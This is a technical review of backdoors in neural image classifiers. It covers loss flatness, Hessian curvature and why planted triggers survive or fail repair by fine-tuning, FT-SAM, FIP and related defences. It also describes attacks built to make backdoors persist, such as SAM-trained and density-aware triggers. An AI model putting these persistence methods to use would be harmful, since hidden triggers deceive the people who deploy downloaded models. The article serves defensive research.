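# Flat loss basins and backdoors that survive repair of a model's weights

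## Backdoors, loss basins and repair in weight space

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On every other input, the network works as its user expects. Many users download a finished model or pay someone else to train one, and whoever trained it may have planted a backdoor. A user who suspects this can try to repair the model by changing its weights (the millions of numbers that training adjusts) until the trigger stops working.

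Light retraining removes some backdoors but not others. One group of researchers attributes survival to flatness, arguing that the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rises so slowly around the backdoored weights that repair never moves them out of the flat region. Another group has measured unusually sharp loss around the weights of backdoored models and repairs the models by flattening it. The two groups could both be right, because a network has a separate loss for every set of examples, and the same weights can be in a flat region for one set and a steep region for another.

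### A backdoored image classifier

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the basic attack in *BadNets*. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images, relabels those images as a class of the attacker's choice, and trains the network on the full set. Using handwritten digits and a single bright pixel as the trigger, they trained one network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, so testing on clean images would not have exposed any of these networks. At most 0.09% of the digits with the bright pixel did not receive the attacker's label. The group also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

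The example used from here on is slightly larger and comes from *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, in which Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel coloured square in the bottom right corner, meant to make the model assign any image to class 0. The model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on images without the trigger, was 91.54%. Its attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered images that produce the attacker's chosen output, was 99.64%. The ASR excludes images that already belong to class 0, because classifying them correctly would count as a success.

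In most of this literature, the defender has the model's weights and a little clean data. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, put the clean sample at 0.1% to 10% of the size of the training set. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) separates a defender who has examples of the true trigger from one who has only clean data, which is the harder and more common case. A defender without the trigger can measure clean accuracy but cannot compute the ASR, and so cannot tell whether the repair has worked. A researcher who planted the backdoor for an experiment can compute both, and nearly every published curve of a backdoor's loss comes from such a researcher.

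The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which is further ordinary training on the clean sample. It works on the patch model. In one run by Pham and colleagues, it cut the ASR from 99.64% to 1.79% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

### The loss as a function of the weights

For a classifier, the usual loss on one example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the example's label. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 5% gives a loss of about 3. The average loss over a set of examples is L(w), where w is the list of all the weights. One can picture w as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and L as the height of the ground there. Training adjusts the weights to reduce L, which moves the point downhill.

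A basin is a connected region of weight space in which a given loss stays low. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. This can be made precise with the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For any unit vector u, uᵀHu is the curvature of the loss along u. H has a set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the greatest curvature in any direction.

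The trace of H is the sum of its eigenvalues. Divided by the number of weights, it gives the average curvature over random directions. Karim and colleagues use both λmax and the trace to measure smoothness, but the two can give very different impressions of the same network. For example, a network with ten million weights, a λmax of 600 and a trace of 6,000 has a curvature of 600 in its most sharply curved direction, but an average curvature of 0.0006 over random directions.

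Curvature measurements also depend on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, where each neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, multiplying the weights and biases feeding a layer by ten and dividing the weights leaving it by ten changes the Hessian but not the function the network computes. Hessian eigenvalues alone are therefore of little use for comparing different architectures. Comparisons are safer between models of the same design trained in similar ways.

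Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for flat places on purpose. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced it to make ordinary models do better on new data. In place of L(w) it lowers the worst loss within a small radius r of the current weights:

min over w of [ max over d with ‖d‖ ≤ r of L(w + d) ]

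Solving the inner problem exactly would take too much computation, so SAM approximates it in two steps. It first computes the gradient of L at w, the direction of steepest ascent, and moves a distance r along it to w + d. It then computes the gradient at w + d and uses it to take an ordinary descent step from the original w. Each update therefore requires two gradient computations instead of one. The full derivative of the objective also includes terms involving the Hessian. Foret and colleagues dropped these for speed, and in an initial trial, restoring them made results worse.

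For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature, λmax, was about 24 at the end of standard training and 1.0 with SAM. The network had no batch normalization, a common rescaling layer, because it makes the Hessian harder to interpret. Near a minimum of the loss, the largest rise within radius r is about ½λmax r². At SAM's default radius of 0.05, that is about 0.03 for the standard network and 0.001 for the SAM network. Both rises are in the training loss. SAM flattens whichever loss it is given, with no guarantee that any other loss will be flat.

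### How far a move raises the backdoor loss

Repair of any kind takes the weights from w to w + D. The backdoor loss, L_b, is the loss on triggered examples labelled with the attacker's target, so the backdoor works where L_b is low. To see what the move does, follow L_b along the straight line from w to w + D. At the start of the line its slope is g·D, where g is the gradient of L_b at w, and its second derivative is DᵀHD, where H is the Hessian of L_b at w. Taylor's theorem, cut off after the second term, then gives

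L_b(w + D) − L_b(w) ≈ g·D + ½ DᵀHD

Near a minimum of L_b the slope is close to zero, so the second term accounts for most of the change in L_b. If θᵢ is the angle between the move and the i-th eigenvector, that term equals ½‖D‖² times the sum of λᵢcos²θᵢ. It is at most ½λmax‖D‖², and it equals this bound only when the move is along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λmax. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) derived this bound for ordinary tasks learned in sequence in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, and Pham and colleagues applied it to backdoors.

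Whether a backdoor survives repair depends on how far and in what direction the weights move, and on the slope and curvature of the backdoor loss along that direction. Suppose the model starts at a minimum with a backdoor loss near zero, and repair moves the weights a distance of 0.1. If the curvature in that direction is 20, the loss rises by ½ × 20 × 0.1² = 0.1. The model still assigns the target class a probability of about 90% on a triggered image with that loss, so the backdoor is intact. If the curvature is 600, the loss rises by 3, the probability drops to about 5%, and the model will almost certainly predict another class.

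The ASR can stay the same while the loss rises, because the model's answer on an image doesn't change as long as the target class keeps more than half the probability, which means a loss below 0.69. In the example above, any curvature up to about 139 would leave the ASR unchanged. Beyond that, the ASR can drop quickly, so a repair that seems to do nothing may have been close to working.

The added loss grows with the square of the move's length. Along the direction of curvature 20, a move would have to be about five and a half times as long to add the same 3 to the loss. The fine-tuning runs of Pham and colleagues are consistent with this. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, fine-tuning left the patch backdoor with an ASR of 93.31% at one step size and 3.09% at twice that size, while clean accuracy was almost the same. Step size is only a proxy for the distance the weights move,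 and larger steps also change which minima training can settle in, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad for a nonlinear function and a sizeable move. They defend it by citing evidence that large networks have well-behaved, almost convex losses near their minima. Another problem, especially serious for backdoors, is that the curvature of this kind of loss shrinks towards zero, along with the loss itself, as the probability of the right label approaches 1. A model that is extremely sure of the attacker's label can therefore have a tiny Hessian at w even if the loss rises steeply a short distance away. Evaluating the loss at several points along the move is a better test than using the Hessian at the starting point alone.

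### Clean loss, backdoor loss and mixed loss

Three losses run through the studies of persistent backdoors. The clean loss L_c is the loss on ordinary examples with their true labels, and L_b is the backdoor loss. The mixed loss is what the attacker's training run actually lowers. If a share p of the training examples carry the trigger, it is

L_m = (1 − p) L_c + p L_b

and the gradients and Hessians combine in the same proportions.

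A model with two weights, u and v, shows how much these can differ. Let the clean loss be 10u² and the backdoor loss 300v², and let a tenth of the examples contain the trigger. The clean loss, the backdoor loss and the combined loss over all examples reach their minimum of zero at u = v = 0.

| Loss | Largest eigenvalue | Rise after a move of 0.1 along u | Rise after a move of 0.1 along v |
|---|---|---|---|
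| Clean | 20 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Backdoor | 600 | 0 | 3 |
| Mixed | 60 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The largest curvature at the same point is 20 on clean examples, 600 on triggered examples and 60 on the mixture. A defender with only clean data would find the v direction perfectly flat, though a short step along it destroys the backdoor. The step raises the mixed loss by only a tenth as much as it raises the loss on triggered examples, because nine in ten examples in the mixture are clean and their loss does not depend on v.

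Real networks show the same split. Pham and colleagues took the conventionally trained patch model and its fine-tuned version and evaluated models at points on the straight line between them. Clean loss and clean accuracy stayed level the whole way. The backdoor loss climbed steadily and the ASR fell to nearly zero. The two models lie in one basin of the clean loss, and only the first lies in the basin of the backdoor loss. (Some repair methods exploit this by searching for curved paths of low clean loss.)

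The formula for the mixture also implies that a flat mixed loss limits how sharp the backdoor loss can be. As long as the clean loss has no downward curvature, the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the backdoor loss is at most that of the mixed loss divided by p, the fraction of triggered examples. If the mixed curvature is 1 and a tenth of the examples are triggered, the backdoor curvature is at most 10, and moving the weights by 0.1 leaves the target class with a probability of at least 95%. If only one example in a hundred is triggered, the bound on the curvature rises to 100 and the guaranteed probability drops to about 61%. A flat mixed loss therefore protects the backdoor less as triggered examples become rarer. Flatness of the clean loss alone doesn't guarantee any protection.

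Papers do not always use the same name for the same loss. Pham and colleagues, in the appendix where they apply the second-order bound, use "backdoor loss" to mean the loss on the mixed training set. Their bound limits how far this mixed loss can rise, but a rise of 0.3 in it could correspond to a rise of 3 in the loss on the triggered images.

At a minimum of the mixed loss, the gradient is zero, so the weighted clean and backdoor gradients must cancel, which gives g_b = −((1 − p)/p) g_c. If a tenth of the examples are triggered, the backdoor gradient is nine times as large as the clean gradient and points the opposite way. Any remaining clean gradient is therefore balanced by the triggered examples. When fine-tuning leaves those examples out, the first step down the clean loss raises the backdoor loss. If training has driven both gradients to nearly zero, this effect disappears too.

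### Catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning on clean data can remove a backdoor, even though the data contain no triggers, because neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting. A network that learns task A and then trains on task B alone tends to lose task A abruptly. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) attributes this to training on B changing the weights that were important for A. Research on continual learning, the study of networks that learn tasks in sequence, treats forgetting as a fault, but a defender can use it to remove a backdoor. In this case the backdoor is task A and the clean sample is task B, which gives the network no training that would preserve the backdoor.

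If forgetting follows the second-order relation, a flat minimum for the first task should reduce it. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled differently for each task. They compared ordinary training with a regime meant to widen minima, using measures such as dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and a falling step size. The forgetting score for the first task was 19.4 when neither task used this regime, 12.5 when only the second did, 4.8 when only the first did, and 1.6 when both did. Using it on the first task had the larger effect, as expected from the relation. But the regime also tends to produce smaller weights and shorter moves through weight space, so the experiment doesn't show that lower curvature caused the whole reduction.

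Forgetting is also far from guaranteed. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a well-trained backdoored model already has a small loss on clean data, so fine-tuning on such data barely moves its weights. In the terms used above, D is too short. The paper's remedy is to create a large loss on purpose by training the model on clean images with random wrong labels until it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor, and then to restore the proper task with correctly labelled images. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of repair methods, reports a similar diagnosis from another group, which found that fine-tuning hardly changed the sizes of the weights and suspected that the model could not leave its local minimum.

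A repair can also move the weights a long way without removing the backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found neurons in backdoored networks that activate on triggered images but stay dormant on clean ones. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every clean image, the weights around it have no effect on the clean loss, so the clean gradient with respect to them is zero. Changing these weights corresponds to moving in the v direction of the two-weight model. Plain fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in that direction, however steep the backdoor loss is along it, so the defender needs another method. The researchers pruned the dormant neurons. They then built an attack that evades pruning by making clean and triggered images use the same neurons, and countered it by pruning and then fine-tuning.

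*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly a tenth of a new task's update, by squared length, lay along the 0.06% of directions in which the old task's loss curved most. This alignment made forgetting roughly a thousand times worse than random moves of the same size would have. It appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. In the early steps of the new task, the second-order estimate tracked the actual rise in the old loss well, while the slope term alone captured little of it. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the update as random with respect to the eigenvectors. Under that assumption, the trace would predict forgetting better than λmax and forgetting would usually be mild, because a random direction in a space of millions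 of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given eigenvector.

Their explanation is that training leaves the weight matrices of a deep network close to low rank, so they pass signals through only a few directions. Because the old task's steep directions and the new task's gradients both go through those matrices, they end up in the same small subspace. For language models, *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) likewise identifies the directions with large eigenvalues as those in which even a small update does the most damage to earlier tasks. If backdoors behave like these ordinary tasks, λmax of the backdoor loss predicts survival better than the trace does, and clean fine-tuning should tend to move the weights in the directions that damage the backdoor most.

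Backdoors may survive clean training because the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor task tend to be orthogonal. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) build on earlier observations of this pattern and analyse the network as if its output were linear in its weights. In this approximation, clean training can move the weights only along the gradients of clean examples. If the gradients of triggered examples are orthogonal to those, the output on triggered images does not change, however long training lasts. Removing the backdoor completely then requires a task whose updates are parallel and opposite to the backdoor's but orthogonal to the clean task's. Zhu and colleagues add that the orthogonality is only approximate, and that for some attacks the two tasks overlap heavily.

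The linear step conflicts with Peng and colleagues' finding that deep networks align old and new tasks even when the data have nothing in common. But none of their old tasks was a backdoor, and a behaviour that relies on neurons dormant for clean images may well escape the effect. The patch model suggests that the effect is partial and varies with the conditions, since the same kind of fine-tuning nearly erased the backdoor on traffic signs at one step size but left it almost intact at half that size. Measuring the angle between a model's fine-tuning move and the steep directions of its backdoor loss would settle the question for that model, but only someone who has the trigger can measure it.

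## Curvature of backdoored classifiers, and repair by flattening

Most of the evidence that backdoored models are unusually sharp comes from one research team. In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) trained two copies of PreActResNet18, a close relative of the ResNet-18 in the patch example, on CIFAR-10. They trained one on clean data and backdoored the other with the TrojanNet attack at a 10% poison rate. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λmax, was 20.13 for the clean model and 616.35 for the backdoored one. The trace was 129.75 for the clean model and 7,097.69 for the backdoored one. The team's 2024 paper on a repair called Fisher Information guided Purification (FIP) extended the comparison to eight attacks. λmax before repair ranged from 514 to 718, roughly 26 to 36 times the clean model's value.

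The team also tracked λmax during training for four attacks. The gap in λmax between honest and backdoored models becomes prominent only late, as the backdoored models learn both of their tasks well. After about 100 epochs (passes through the training data), clean accuracy and ASR have nearly levelled off, and every backdoored model is much sharper than the honest one. The team attributes the sharper minimum to the backdoored model having to fit two data distributions, clean and triggered.

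### Which loss the team measured

The two papers describe the loss behind these numbers differently. In 2023 the team computed it on the clean training set. In 2024 it used training images with their true labels, and the appendix makes clear that these include the triggered images, each with the label it had before the attack. The 2024 measurements used a single batch of 200 images. Yet for the four attacks tabulated in both papers, the λmax and trace of the unrepaired models agree to the last printed digit. For BadNets they are 573.8 and 6,625.8 both times. The papers probably report the same measurements, and one of them misdescribes the data. (The trace of the TrojanNet model also differs between a figure, at 7,097.69, and the tables, at 8,046.4, though λmax matches.)

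If the images were all clean, the measurements give only the curvature of the clean loss, and the curvature of the backdoor loss is still unknown. A poorer fit to the clean data could explain some of the sharpness, since the TrojanNet model's clean accuracy was 89.57% and the honest model's was 95.21%. The poorer fit is unlikely to explain all of the sharpness, because another backdoored model had a λmax of 715.5 even though its clean accuracy was 94.11%. That model had a blended-image backdoor, whose trigger is a faint picture mixed into the whole photograph.

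If the batch contained triggered images with their true labels, the loss is neither the clean, the backdoor nor the mixed loss. Take a classifier with two classes and a triggered image. Let z be the score of the target class minus the score of the true class, and let s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) be the probability of the target. The backdoor loss is −ln s, and the loss under the true label is −ln(1 − s). Their Hessians are

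H_b = s(1 − s) ∇z∇zᵀ − (1 − s) ∇²z

H_t = s(1 − s) ∇z∇zᵀ + s ∇²z

where ∇z and ∇²z are the gradient and Hessian of the score difference with respect to the weights. In a working backdoor s is close to 1. H_b is then close to zero, while H_t is close to ∇²z, which can be large. So the same weights can have a tiny Hessian for the backdoor loss and a large one for the true-label loss. Nor are they near a minimum of the true-label loss on that image, because its value is high and its gradient is about ∇z. "Sharp minimum" would be the wrong description.

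A successful repair would also reduce this curvature automatically. Once the model confidently gives triggered images their true labels, s is close to 0, and both terms of H_t are too. On this reading, finding that repaired models are flatter adds little to finding that the repair worked.

### A theorem about smoothness

In the FIP paper, Karim and colleagues support the measurements with a theorem about Lipschitz constants. A gradient has Lipschitz constant K if moving the weights any distance d, from any starting point, changes the gradient by at most K·d. The Hessian then has no eigenvalue above K. Theorem 1 assumes that the gradient has constant K_c on clean examples and K_b on poisoned ones. It concludes that K_c < K_b and that the gradient of the backdoored model's loss, over all training images with their true labels, has constant K_b. For a model without a backdoor, the constant K_c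 is enough, so the team infers that its loss is smoother.

The proof depends on the inequality K_c < K_b, which says that poisoned data have the larger constant. It assumes this inequality, based on a description of how backdoors behave, and does not derive it. The argument is that the model has memorised the trigger and responds to it through a small group of very sensitive weights. On this account, a slight change to those weights makes the model ignore the trigger and recognise the rest of the image. The gradient on triggered images with true labels is therefore large before the change and small after it, while the gradient on clean images hardly changes. The team cites earlier work on sensitive neurons for these premises about trained networks.

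The premise that a slight change to the weights disables the trigger is also the point in dispute. If it always held, no backdoor would survive fine-tuning, but the traffic-sign backdoor of Pham and colleagues did at the smaller step size. Even where the premise holds, it compares the two gradients for only one pair of nearby weight settings, whereas a Lipschitz constant covers every pair. A clean gradient that changes slowly near the trained weights may change quickly elsewhere.

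Even if K_b is larger, the constant is an upper limit on curvature over the whole region of weights considered, so it does not determine the curvature at the point training reaches. The networks that Foret and colleagues trained on the same images with and without SAM ended at very different curvatures, although the training loss was the same function of the weights and so had the same Lipschitz constant. The theorem's limit is also looser than necessary. Averaging over examples gives a limit of (1 − p)K_c + pK_b, where p is the share of images that are triggered. If a tenth of the images are triggered and K_b is ten times K_c, this limit is 1.9K_c, while the theorem's is 10K_c.

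### Fine-tuning with SAM

Whether or not the theorem holds, it suggests repairing a model by moving it to a flatter region of the loss. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) had already done this with SAM, but for a different reason, which was that ordinary fine-tuning could leave a backdoor largely intact. On CIFAR-10, 100 epochs of fine-tuning on a clean sample one-twentieth the size of the training set lowered the ASR of a blended-image backdoor only from 97.71% to 82.22%.

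They then looked at the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer, whose weight norms (overall sizes) had hardly changed. They judged how involved each neuron was in the backdoor by how much its activation on an image changed when the trigger was added. The gradients were small, and no larger for the most involved neurons than for the rest. The most involved neurons also tended to have large weight norms, which the group thinks lets the trigger's features override the normal ones.

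Their method, FT-SAM, is fine-tuning with a version of SAM that pushes hardest on large weights:

min over w of [ max over d with ‖T⁻¹d‖ ≤ r of L_c(w + d) ]

Here T is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights, so the size limit applies to each weight's change relative to its own magnitude. To a first approximation, the worst perturbation of weight i is r·wᵢ²gᵢ/‖Tg‖, where g is the gradient of the clean loss. If two weights have the same gradient and one is ten times as large as the other, its perturbation is a hundred times as large. After FT-SAM, the norms were smaller and more even, and the largest norms had changed the most.

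Every loss term in the formula is the clean loss, so FT-SAM affects the backdoor only because the backdoor happens to depend on large weights. Shrinking those weights could remove the backdoor even if the clean loss did not become flatter. Zhu and colleagues support their explanation with evidence about norms and gradients rather than curvature.

FT-SAM works well against conventionally trained backdoors, but it fails to remove some that Pham and colleagues built with SAM. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM lowered the average ASR from 95.71% to 2.47%, while plain fine-tuning left it at 38.81%. With FT-SAM, average clean accuracy rose from 91.24% to 92.10%, mainly because two of the backdoored models started at about 84.5% and gained more than six points. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ASR fell from 89.64% to 1.16% and accuracy dropped by about four points.

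The two teams report very different results for plain fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning with a clean sample of 1% left their blended-image backdoor at an ASR of 87.98%. In 2023 Karim and colleagues reported 4.77% for the same type of attack, dataset, architecture and sample size. Differences in how the teams trained the models or blended the images may explain the gap. Karim and colleagues' backdoors may also have been sharper and therefore easier to remove, but we can't check this without curvature measurements for Zhu and colleagues' models.

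### Natural gradients and the Fisher penalty

The repair in the 2023 paper changes only the last layer, which has 5,120 weights for CIFAR-10. Ordinary fine-tuning of that layer follows g, the gradient of the clean loss, while natural gradient fine-tuning follows F⁻¹g. F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of hhᵀ over clean examples, where h is the gradient of the log-probability of the example's label. F approximates how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the weights move. Multiplying g by F⁻¹ lengthens steps in directions that barely affect the outputs and shortens those in directions that affect them a lot.

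The team's results for the BadNets model were:

| Repair | λmax | Trace | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 573.8 | 6,625.8 | 100% | 92.96% |
| Whole network, ordinary gradient | 4.42 | 25.36 | 4.87% | 85.92% |
| Last layer, ordinary gradient | 556.1 | 6,726.3 | 98.27% | 90.17% |
| Last layer, natural gradient | 2.79 | 16.94 | 1.86% | 88.32% |

Backdoor removal also coincided with flattening for the other three attacks in the comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network reduced λmax more than a hundredfold, although its objective does not reward flatness. Both successful repairs left the model much flatter than the model trained without a backdoor, whose λmax was about 20. Merely returning to normal would not make a backdoored model that flat, so part of the flattening must have another cause. One candidate is greater confidence on clean images, which lowers the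 curvature of this kind of loss whether or not the model has a backdoor.

When a linear last layer is trained on top of frozen features, the loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. The ordinary gradient therefore can't be failing there because it is stuck in a bad local minimum, which is the explanation Karim and colleagues suggest. Slow progress fits the results better. When they extended ordinary training of the last layer from 100 epochs to 2,500, the ASR of the blended-image backdoor fell to 7.13%, although that of BadNets was still 82.34%.

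The natural gradient may succeed because it moves further along directions in which the clean loss barely changes. Suppose the clean loss has a curvature of 20 and a gradient of 0.01 along u, and a curvature of 0.02 and a gradient of 0.001 along v. Near a good fit, the Fisher matrix F is close to the Hessian, so its entries here are about 20 and 0.02. An ordinary gradient step goes ten times as far along u as along v, while a natural-gradient step goes a hundred times as far along v as along u. If the backdoor depends on v, the natural-gradient step will damage it much sooner, regardless of how the flatness of the clean loss changes.

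FIP, the method of 2024, penalises sharpness directly. It minimises

L_c(w) + a·Tr(F) + (b/2) Σ F̄ᵢ(wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)²

where a and b are constants, w̄ is the list of backdoored weights, and F̄ᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of F at those weights, computed on clean data. The middle term is a cheap substitute for λmax. When the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, λmax is at most its trace, and near a good fit the trace is close to that of F. Because the trace of hhᵀ is the squared length of h, the term equals the average squared length of the gradient on single clean examples. FIP therefore flattens the clean loss, as FT-SAM does.

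The last term discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images. It adapts a penalty that *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* used to preserve performance on an old task while the network learned a new one. In FIP, the remaining weights, possibly including those of the backdoor, are free to change. A faster version adjusts only the singular values of each weight matrix (the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions). This reduces the number of values to adjust in one typical layer from 819,200 to 256.

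Karim and colleagues also ran the fast version without the flattening term. Averaged over eight attacks, the ASR was 4.6%, compared with 1.5% for the full method and almost 100% before repair. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from fine-tuning the singular values while preserving performance on the clean task. The flattening term lowered the ASR by about three more percentage points.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether flatness protects a backdoor. In it, an attacker who knows about FIP adds a sharpness penalty to the original training run, presumably on the mixed loss. At the strongest penalty, the ASR was 76.04% instead of 100% before repair, and 6.95% instead of 1.86% after repair. The flatter backdoor was harder to plant and slightly harder to remove, but FIP still removed most of it.

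### How FIP and FT-SAM compare

Over 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, FIP lowered the ASR by 95.86 points and clean accuracy by 2.28 points on average. In the same tests, according to Karim and colleagues, FT-SAM lowered the ASR by 94.29 points and clean accuracy by 4.53 points. On these figures, the two methods remove backdoors about equally well, but FIP lowers clean accuracy by about half as much.

The FT-SAM figures are hard to rely on, however, because several of them also appear in the 2023 paper as results for adversarial weight masking, a different defence. The duplicated figures are those for the blended-image attack (an ASR of 2.13% and an accuracy of 88.93%) and TrojanNet (5.41% and 86.45%), and the average accuracy loss of 4.53 points. One of the two columns is probably mislabelled. The curvature results have a similar problem. For all four attacks, the models repaired with FIP and those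 repaired with the natural gradient have the same λmax, trace and ASR to the last digit, although the two methods change different weights.

Zhu and colleagues report better results for their own method than the FIP comparison does. With 1% clean data, the amount used in that comparison, their results average an ASR of 2.2% and an accuracy loss of 0.9 points, or about 2.1 points if the two models whose accuracy rose are excluded. The attacks and training runs are not identical, so these averages cannot rank the methods, but they suggest that FIP's advantage in accuracy is small at best.

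### Rescaling the weights

All the Hessian figures above are open to the objection that curvature depends on how the weights are scaled. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) credits this objection in part to a 2017 paper by Dinh and colleagues.

A toy network with a single ReLU neuron outputs b·max(0, a·x), and its loss on the one example x = 1 is ½(output − 1)². At a = b = 1, the loss is zero and the curvature along each weight is 1. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves the output the same for every x, but lowers the curvature along a to 0.01 and raises the curvature along b to 100. A factor of only about 5.5 would change the curvature along b thirtyfold, which is about the size of the gap in λmax between the honest and TrojanNet models.

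Two models trained by the same recipe are unlikely to differ that much by chance. But if neurons tied to a backdoor do have unusually large weights, as Zhu and colleagues found, the difference would be systematic, and λmax does not correct for it. In the same example, a can grow without limit, so no finite Lipschitz constant covers all possible weights, and Theorem 1 holds only within some bounded region. FIP's penalty can also fall without any change in the model's behaviour. For the same error on an example, the squared gradient is about fifty times smaller at a = b = 1 than at a = 10 and b = 0.1.

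Measuring each weight's movement relative to its size answers the objection. In the example, multiplying each curvature by the square of its weight gives 1 for both weights, before and after the rescaling. Magnitude-aware sharpness applies the same idea to whole networks. It is the largest rise in the loss over all moves d with ‖T⁻¹d‖ ≤ r, the neighbourhood that FT-SAM also uses.

Tan and colleagues did measure a backdoored model this way. They trained two copies of VGG-16, an older image network, on CIFAR-10 and poisoned 1% of the images for one of them with BadNets. The two had almost the same clean accuracy, but on the clean training set, a magnitude-aware measure based on the length of the gradient was 1.7 times as high for the backdoored copy. The measure is not a Hessian eigenvalue, so the ratio is not directly comparable with the thirtyfold gap. The result does show that a backdoored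 model can be sharper on clean data after correcting for scale.

Their own measure, directional sharpness, separated the two copies much more clearly, by a factor of about 16. To compute it, they take ten small SAM steps from the finished weights, each on 16 randomly chosen training images. At each step they record the squared sharpness divided by the loss, and the measure is the standard deviation of the logarithms of these ratios. Small batches matter because gradients from different images can point in opposing directions and cancel, which hides how steep the loss is on each image. The gradients cancel less over 16 images than over the full training set.

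Models without backdoors can also have high values. A model trained with a tenth of its labels wrong scored nearly six times as high as its honest counterpart, and in another test an honest model trained without SAM scored five times as high as one trained with it. The measurements confirm that planting a backdoor can roughen the loss on clean images. Because they use only clean images, they don't show how far the weights can move before the trigger stops working.

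### A backdoor placed away from clean data

An attacker can make a backdoor persistent without trying to flatten anything. In *DSA*, short for density-aware sample-specific attack, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) start from where triggered images lie relative to clean ones. Suppose a share p of the training images are triggered, and the victim's training produces the best possible classifier for the poisoned data. The probability it gives the target class at an image x is

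[(1 − p) q(x) m(x) + p q_b(x)] / [(1 − p) q(x) + p q_b(x)]

where q and q_b are the densities of clean and triggered images at x, and m is the probability an honest classifier would give the target. Take p = 0.01 and m = 0. Where the two densities are equal, the model gives the target a probability of 1%. Where triggered images are a thousand times as dense as clean ones, it gives 91%. The attacker therefore gains by adding a faint perturbation, different for each image, that moves it to a region where clean images are rare.

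The same placement should make the backdoor hard to repair. A defender's clean sample contains almost nothing near the triggered images, so fine-tuning on it should do little to change the model's outputs there.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack against feature shift tuning, a repair they describe as having a sharpness-aware objective. Across four datasets and three poisoning rates, the attack success rate (ASR) after repair was between 31.5% and 100%, compared with at most 13.8% for the six other attacks tested. On CIFAR-10, the ASR after repair was 87.8% with 5% of the training images poisoned and 60.2% with 0.5%. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay dormant on clean images, disabled the backdoor only after removing nearly all 512 filters, which also ruined clean accuracy. The main results do not include FT-SAM, so it is unknown how well this backdoor would survive it.

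One of their experiments changed how well the backdoor persisted without changing the victim's architecture. The attacker designs the triggers using a separate clean classifier, and the group tried several, from 1.2 million weights down to 262,000. Before repair, the ASR was always above 99%. After the feature-extraction layers were fine-tuned, it was 78.68% with the largest classifier and 12.87% with the smallest. Backdoors that look equally strong before repair can therefore differ greatly in how well they survive it, depending on the triggers alone.

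The group explains the backdoor's persistence by the direction in which repair moves the weights. If clean fine-tuning avoids the steep directions of the backdoor loss, the backdoor can persist even if that loss is not flat. The results do not rule out flatness as an explanation, because better-placed triggers might also produce a flatter backdoor loss. Comparing the curvature of that loss for the strongest and weakest triggers would help to separate the two explanations.

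The results fit less well with the idea that flattening the clean loss is enough to remove a backdoor. If feature shift tuning flattened that loss as intended, these models have a flat clean loss and still have a working backdoor, which is possible in the two-weight model.

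## Repair by weight perturbation and by low-loss paths

FT-SAM and FIP move a model to a flatter region of the loss near the backdoored weights. An older method follows a curve through weight space along which the clean loss stays low while the backdoor disappears. It relies on mode connectivity, the finding that a path of low loss can often join two separately trained networks.

Garipov and colleagues described a way to find low-loss paths between trained networks in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018). For one pair of fully connected networks, the training loss was about 0.018 at both ends of the path. It rose to 0.657 on the straight line between them but never exceeded 0.024 on the curve the group trained.

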